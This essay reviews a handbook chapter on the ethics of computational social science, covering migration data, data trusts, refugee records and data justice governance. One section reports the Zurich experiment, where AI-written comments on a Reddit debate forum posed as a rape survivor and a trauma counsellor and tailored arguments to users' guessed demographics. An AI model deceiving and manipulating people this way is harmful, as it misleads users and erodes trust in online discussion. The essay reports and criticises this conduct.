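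Like data protection law, the list of high-risk uses in migration in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, protects people mainly as individuals. It covers systems that assess the risk a particular person poses, help officials examine an individual's application, or identify someone. It does not cover forecasts of total arrivals. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but an agency that uses a model in policymaking could not rely on that exemption.

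### Why ethics review misses so much

An ethics committee can consider questions that the law doesn't cover, such as whether a study is worth doing and who will benefit. Taylor says that computational social scientists usually avoid these questions. They collect data remotely and never meet the people it describes, so they don't think of their work as research on human subjects. They also see their work as informing an intervention, whereas a medical trial carries one out.

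The way universities are organised adds to the problem. Many projects start in departments of computer science, economics or data science, and universities usually register a project as social science only if someone in a social science faculty leads it. At the European level, a project gets an ethics check if its leader declares on the application that it uses personal data. A team using Frontex's monthly totals could truthfully answer no, and nobody would then ask what a government might do with the forecast.

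Taylor takes the point about definitions from Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford, who examined the American rules in 2016. These rules largely left public datasets outside ethics review, on the assumption that using public information could do little further harm. Metcalf and Crawford argued that the harm depends on what researchers do with the data. One of their cases was a study that used geographical profiling to identify the anonymous street artist Banksy, drawing a new conclusion from facts that were already public. Metcalf and Crawford call the people who bear such consequences the "downstream subjects" of research.

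Taylor gives no figures for how many studies go through review, so her account of the rules explains how a project could escape it but not how often this happens. Some projects do face scrutiny, as the refugee challenge did from its own committee. Her description of what reviewers look for is better supported. The European Research Council's committee checks compliance with data protection law and traditional concerns such as the sharing of benefits. Consent normally comes from the data intermediary, for example a phone company, and researchers have a strong incentive to promise broad benefits to society without mentioning who might be harmed. A committee could approve the map of Syrians' workplaces on these terms, since the data was de-identified and the stated purpose was better policy.

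Even a much better ethics committee would have limited reach. A university committee would not ordinarily review EASO's reports, which were the routine work of a public agency, or the Greek coast guard's purchase of software through a tender. The supervisor could stop EASO because a public body that handles personal data has to point to a law that allows it, and EASO could not. Taylor's summary of data protection as hiding identities understates this requirement, which achieved more in her own example than any principle of research ethics did.

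A newer check applies to research on online platforms. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under the Digital Services Act for data that the largest platforms do not publish. National regulators vet the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and need it to study risks that the platforms create in the EU. The company no longer decides who gets this data, which removes one of Taylor's complaints about access. The users whose posts are in the data still have no part in the decision.

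### Data trusts and the power to refuse

A data trust would give the people in the data an indirect say in how it is used. A trustee with a fiduciary duty to them decides who may use the data and on what terms. A single phone customer has no bargaining power against a network operator, but a trustee representing a million customers might turn down a harmful project or insist on a safer one. The trustee could also consider effects on the group, which individual consent cannot address.

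Taylor finds data trusts promising if the data stays in the jurisdiction where people created it and someone can represent those people. Cross-border research often meets neither condition. When foreign researchers want phone records from a poorer country, the operator removes identities and aggregates the data before releasing it. This puts the operator in the fiduciary's position, though it has its own business to protect. By the time a trustee in Europe could become involved, the important decisions have already been made elsewhere.

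For the refugee challenge, a real alternative would have meant appointing a trustee to represent every Syrian refugee in Turkey. Taylor asks whether that trustee could have had any power. The refugees had few rights they could enforce against the company, the government or the researchers, and they were busy surviving. A trustee who objected to a project would have had little leverage. The refugees might also have disagreed among themselves, since a family hoping for a school place and a man working without a permit could want opposite things from the same dataset. Taylor fears that such a trustee would end up serving an official idea of the public good.

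EU law has nonetheless moved towards intermediaries. When the Data Governance Act was still a proposal, Taylor expected it to make much more data available by removing friction from "altruistic" sharing. The version adopted in 2022 requires intermediaries that help people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interests, which is close to a fiduciary duty. This duty is most useful to people who already have such rights and can go to a European regulator. It is much less useful to a refugee whose records a Turkish company has turned into anonymous totals.

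Her deeper objection is that data trusts are usually set up on the assumption that the data will be shared, so only the terms are left to decide. She draws on Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Scholars in this field, including Rainie and colleagues, question whether sharing and reuse should be the starting point for people in vulnerable situations. Taylor concludes that if such people cannot refuse, further ideas about governance "cease to be ethical choices". For example, a refugee might be allowed to choose between two privacy settings but not to keep their records out of the study, which is the more important choice.

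People can easily refuse to take part in research when researchers approach them directly. The EUAA runs anonymous, voluntary online surveys of adult asylum seekers and refugees about their journeys and their reasons for leaving, in ten languages including Arabic, Somali and Pashto. The results go mainly to asylum authorities, so the surveys serve much the same users as EASO's social media reports did, but people who distrust those authorities can choose not to take part.

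One person's refusal changes very little in an analysis of phone records or search totals. If a tenth of the Syrians in the refugee dataset had opted out, the map of informal work would have looked much the same. Only the group as a whole could have refused effectively, and it would again have faced the difficulty of finding a representative. One way round this is to forbid analysis of a vulnerable group's records until the group has a credible way of agreeing. A weak trustee would then need only to withhold consent, which is easier than stopping a project that a ministry and a phone company already support.

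A strict version of that default might have delayed Togo's emergency cash payments. Taylor accepts that migrants and other disadvantaged people may generate information that others need, for example about conflicts, environmental change or failing public services. She thinks the main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a public benefit, and that this calls for democratic discussion. If the data is about people outside the EU, that discussion would have to include many people who cannot vote there.

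## Taylor's proposals, and the replies to them

At the end of her chapter, Taylor briefly makes two proposals and leaves many of the details open. The first is for ethics reviewers to ask whether a study should happen when people are too weak to refuse it themselves. The second is to let the people the data is about choose the research questions.

### Extending ethics review

Taylor wants every CSS study that uses data on people and informs an intervention to get the review that universities give to social research on human subjects, even if the researchers never meet those people. Reviewers would also consider proportionality, fairness and whether the method suits the question. She doesn't define these terms, but the rest of the chapter suggests what she means.

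Proportionality means weighing the benefits of a study against the harm of making people visible. A reviewer would also ask whether less intrusive data could answer the question. Fairness is about who benefits and who is harmed. On method, a reviewer would ask whom the data leaves out and whether the researchers know the place well enough to interpret the data. Taylor thinks an intervention designed without local knowledge will probably be flawed, so a poor method can be an ethical problem as well as a scientific one.

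In an invented example, a city council plans to close two of its nine libraries and wants to buy location data from phone apps to find out which are used least. The reviewer might first ask why the council needs phone data, since a counter on each door would record visits without showing where people went next. The council might reply that it wants to know which neighbourhoods visitors come from. The reviewer could then ask who else might get the data, because homeless people may shelter in a library that opens late, and the police could use the data to find them.

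Young children and some older people do not carry phones, so the branches they use would look emptier in the data than they are. The data also would not show how many people would come if a branch opened on Saturdays. The reviewer might therefore allow the council to buy visit totals for each neighbourhood, require a survey of residents, and refuse access to anyone's full location history.

Review on this scale would add a lot of work. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers examined mentioned ethics review, though some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it. It is also hard to say which studies "inform" an intervention, since research on how people move around a city may influence a transport plan years later. Taylor hopes that demand from researchers and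 policymakers will bring about the change. That seems optimistic, given her own conclusion that policymakers favour CSS partly for its remote methods and very large datasets.

David Leslie's chapter, which follows Taylor's in the handbook, is more procedural. He groups the ethical problems of CSS under five headings: the treatment of research subjects, the effects on communities, the quality of the research, its integrity, and equity in who gets to do it. He wants researchers to consider a project's context, anticipate its effects and consult the people affected throughout. His practical steps include impact assessments, checks for bias and a record of what happens to the data at each stage. Leslie gives research teams much clearer instructions than Taylor does. But the team itself would carry out many of the steps, whereas Taylor relies more on outsiders who might object to the whole project.

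### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In an experiment linked to the University of Zurich, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in an online forum. An ethics committee had seen the plan beforehand, so the kind of review that Taylor wants to extend did not stop the experiment.

The forum was r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments that the researchers posted there between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model compared them, and the winning reply appeared after a random delay. Some replies took account of the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The instructions for this step, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands'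 Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Some of the accounts supposedly belonged to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 42.9% of the comments, the supposed author claimed some identity or personal experience. They classed 46.1% as targeting an identity, though even a passing reference to teenagers or American tourists could count.

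The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the application in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, it covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, one of which would use AI agents in online forums. In a post preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators say the researchers relied on a rule that allowed group applications before the details of each study were settled. They also say the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee had not reviewed the experiment the researchers ran.

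Even so, the committee identified the main problems. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so complying would have ruled out the experiment in this form. The university says the committee's advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead. They later told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

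The moderators complained to the university after the researchers contacted them in March 2025. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication. The university initially defended publication, saying the study's insights were important and its risks "minimal". After the moderators made the experiment public in April, the researchers decided not to publish.

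It is still unclear who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment afterwards. At the time, Zurich's data protection commissioner had not yet determined whether to investigate the university or individuals.

A reviewer who asked Taylor's questions would have found further weaknesses, including one concerning proportionality. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's users. A test of this kind can't show how people respond in a live debate, but a reviewer could have asked the researchers to try it first.

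As for fairness, the experiment harmed the forum as well as the people who received the comments. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, from the University of Melbourne, criticises the method because the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. The AI was reportedly three to six times as successful as humans at changing views, but that figure means less if some of the accounts it persuaded were bots.

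Better questions would probably not have stopped the experiment, because the committee had already asked some good ones. The committee needed the power to refuse permission, and the researchers should have had to return to it when their design changed. Taylor calls for "real checks and balances on what research can be done", which suggests she would support both, but she does not say who should have the final word. Leslie's approach would have prompted the team to reconsider its plans as they changed. But the researchers say they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, so they might well have passed their own assessment.

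The bioethicist Samia Hurst proposes a more specific safeguard in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She says researchers need the consent of a community's authorities, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils. She would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, explain the study to participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The moderators say they would have refused. The Reddit forum therefore had a recognised representative who could refuse on the group's behalf, which the Syrian refugees in Turkey lacked. Hurst admits she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist, which is another reason to review a project again while it is under way.

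### Research whose subjects choose the questions

The people studied in CSS usually have little say in the research, but Taylor draws on two exceptions for her second proposal.

In *citizen sensing*, people collect data about their surroundings to raise public awareness or change policy. For example, residents might measure the noise from a motorway and take their readings to the council. Taylor wants to formalise and standardise such methods so that policymakers can use the results more easily. She describes *sousveillance*, which means watching the powerful from below, as an informal version of citizen sensing.

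- In Tehran, women tracked the morality police through the city so that they could avoid them.
- Gig workers in Berlin collected data to work out how a platform calculated its fees, and used it to challenge the company's labour practices.
- The campaign group AlgorithmWatch used crowdsourced data to investigate credit scoring by Schufa, the German credit bureau.

In all three cases, people used data to examine an institution that had power over them. Taylor calls this participatory action research, in which the research subjects set the agenda and the aim is to advance social justice.

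Critics have traditionally dismissed such work as unsystematic, unreliable and too local to guide policy. Taylor replies that the methods can be rigorous, and that "the entire point" of sousveillance is that it does not scale, because people devise it for a particular problem. Her reply works well for Tehran, where a woman choosing a street needs to know where the patrols are today and a national average would be useless.

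It works less well for the other two cases. One worker's payslip reveals little about a fee formula, as does one person's credit record about how a bureau scores millions. Both projects become more informative as more people contribute, and their findings could apply to everyone the company deals with. But people who volunteer their credit records may differ from those who do not, so a regulator might not be able to estimate from the sample how many people had unfair scores. It could still use the evidence as grounds for demanding the company's own data.

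Policymakers often need to compare places, too. Residents of one noisy street can show that they have a problem but not that theirs is the worst in the city, and a council with money for only one noise barrier has to choose where to put it. Standard instruments and methods would help, which is presumably why Taylor wants to standardise citizen sensing. But a standard form might leave no room for the residents' own question.

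*The politics of data justice* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that many data justice projects favour participation as a remedy with little explanation of what it means under authoritarian governments. Women in Tehran, for example, could collect information about the police, but they could not take it to the authorities and expect a change in policy. The police might also use the same information to see which streets women were taking to avoid them. Taylor's warning about dual use therefore applies to sousveillance, although she doesn't say so.

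Starting with people's own questions can also change what data a study needs. Syrian workers in Turkey might have wanted to know which employers failed to pay wages. They could not have learned this from phone records. A survey designed with the workers would have been smaller and slower than the analysis of Türk Telekom's records, but it could have answered their question.

Taylor ends by asking, without answering, whether CSS can serve social justice while it remains focused on policy and optimisation, or whether governance should aim only for legal compliance and less harm. Even the lower aim would rule out some projects. A strong ethics committee could have rejected the map of informal work in Turkey on grounds of harm alone. Social justice in Taylor's sense also requires that the people studied help decide what the research is for. Her first proposal could achieve the lower aim without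 her second.

### Four benchmarks for data and AI

Taylor developed a broader answer with colleagues at the Global Data Justice project. In their 2022 study for the European Parliament, Lopez Solano and colleagues argue that generally only powerful, well-resourced organisations can develop and deploy AI, and that most depend on commercial computing infrastructure. They propose four benchmarks for judging whether a governance system spreads that power more widely.

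The first benchmark is *preserving and strengthening public infrastructure and public goods*. Lopez Solano and colleagues want governments to begin with a specific good, such as fair access to housing or education, and then decide what data and computing it requires. They also want to protect public systems from capture by large technology companies. A city that used AI to allocate social housing might appear to meet this benchmark but still depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or withdraw the service.

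*Inclusiveness* means that different groups in society help to decide what data and AI are for. Lopez Solano and colleagues stress collective decisions, because a person who clicks "accept" or "refuse" cannot influence the options. They add that bodies other than governments can also use data in the public interest. This benchmark is close to Taylor's second proposal in the handbook.

*Contestability and accountability* require that people can challenge a system and that someone has to answer for it. Lopez Solano and colleagues suggest giving some oversight to associations, municipalities and provinces, alongside existing regulators, because, they argue, harm from AI often builds up gradually across many people. A housing association might notice that the same scoring system had rejected dozens of its members, while a national regulator saw only a few seemingly unrelated complaints.

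The fourth benchmark, *global responsibility*, extends these concerns beyond the EU. Lopez Solano and colleagues recommend two sets of principles. Under the FAIR principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The CARE principles, which they recommend where power over data is unequal, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The two sets can conflict, because FAIR makes data easier to reuse, whereas a community with authority to control its data may refuse to share it.

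*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmarks as a reformulation of the governance agenda in Taylor's 2017 framework. The benchmarks describe what institutions should be like, whereas the pillars concerned a person's claims. This change partly answers the earlier criticism that she said too little about power in her framework.

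The 2025 article uses the benchmarks to test six models of data governance. The 2022 study describes the same models and some of their difficulties:

| Model | Who makes the decisions | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | Public institutions, with public consultation | The infrastructure may cost too much to sustain |
| Data collaborative | Companies and public bodies, through a third party | The companies may dominate the third party |
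| Data commons | A sector or interest group with shared rules | Sharing may go against what people expected when they provided the data |
| Data cooperative | People who join voluntarily | Some members may have more power than others |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | An Indigenous community | In New Zealand, progress beyond official statistics has been complicated |
| Personal data sovereignty | Each individual, through new intermediaries | It treats data as a commodity and assumes that people are free to bargain |

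Lopez Solano and colleagues conclude that none of these tools is useful by itself. They say large technology companies have used the idea of data trusts in other regions to gain control of the public value of data. A trust set up to improve access to housing might still work well if tenants could hold the trustees to that purpose. The benchmarks are more useful for finding the models' weaknesses than for ranking them, since a cooperative might be very inclusive but too small to build public infrastructure.

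### The replies of 2025

Two scholars who have long worked on data justice responded to the article in the same journal, *Dialogues on Digital Society*. Both supported its aims but questioned how far governance could achieve them.

Hintz (2025) of Cardiff University writes in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* that the article needs to say more about how affected people would take part in decisions. He accepts that institutions such as trusts and cooperatives can help expose and limit politically targeted uses of AI, such as a government's choice to look for benefit fraud but not tax evasion. But he thinks they will probably need support from strategies that address the political and economic conditions behind such choices. A data trust might reveal that a government was checking only benefit claimants, but it could not make the government investigate tax evaders.

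Hintz draws on the Data Justice Lab's research into public participation in Britain. In citizen juries, a small group of residents learns about an issue, discusses it and often makes recommendations. The research found that people without expertise could discuss AI in enough depth to develop policy proposals, some of which directly affected policy. But participants usually had no power to decide, and organisers could steer discussion towards accepting a use of data. This evidence supports Taylor's view that the people represented in the data can help to set the questions, but it also shows how easily an institution can consult them while keeping control. Hintz wants activism and civil-society campaigns to continue alongside formal participation.

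In *What role can governance play in data justice?*, Lina Dencik (2025) calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered but questions their timing. She thinks powerful interests that want AI to develop without restraint have pushed governance aside, especially proposals for public control or a right to refuse. In her view, the benchmarks will mean little unless they take account of these politics and connect with political mobilisation around data justice. Her argument also bears on the 2023 chapter, in which Taylor hoped that researchers and policymakers would ask for better review. If they now have less reason to ask for it, pressure will have to come from people outside their institutions, as it did from Reddit's moderators.

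Taylor, de Souza and colleagues replied in September 2025 with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They consider whether what they call the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete, and set out arguments for contesting its capture and present limitations. In their title they accept much of the critics' point, since rules for data cannot by themselves control the companies and governments that use it, but the word "also" keeps the original claim that data is one of the things to govern.
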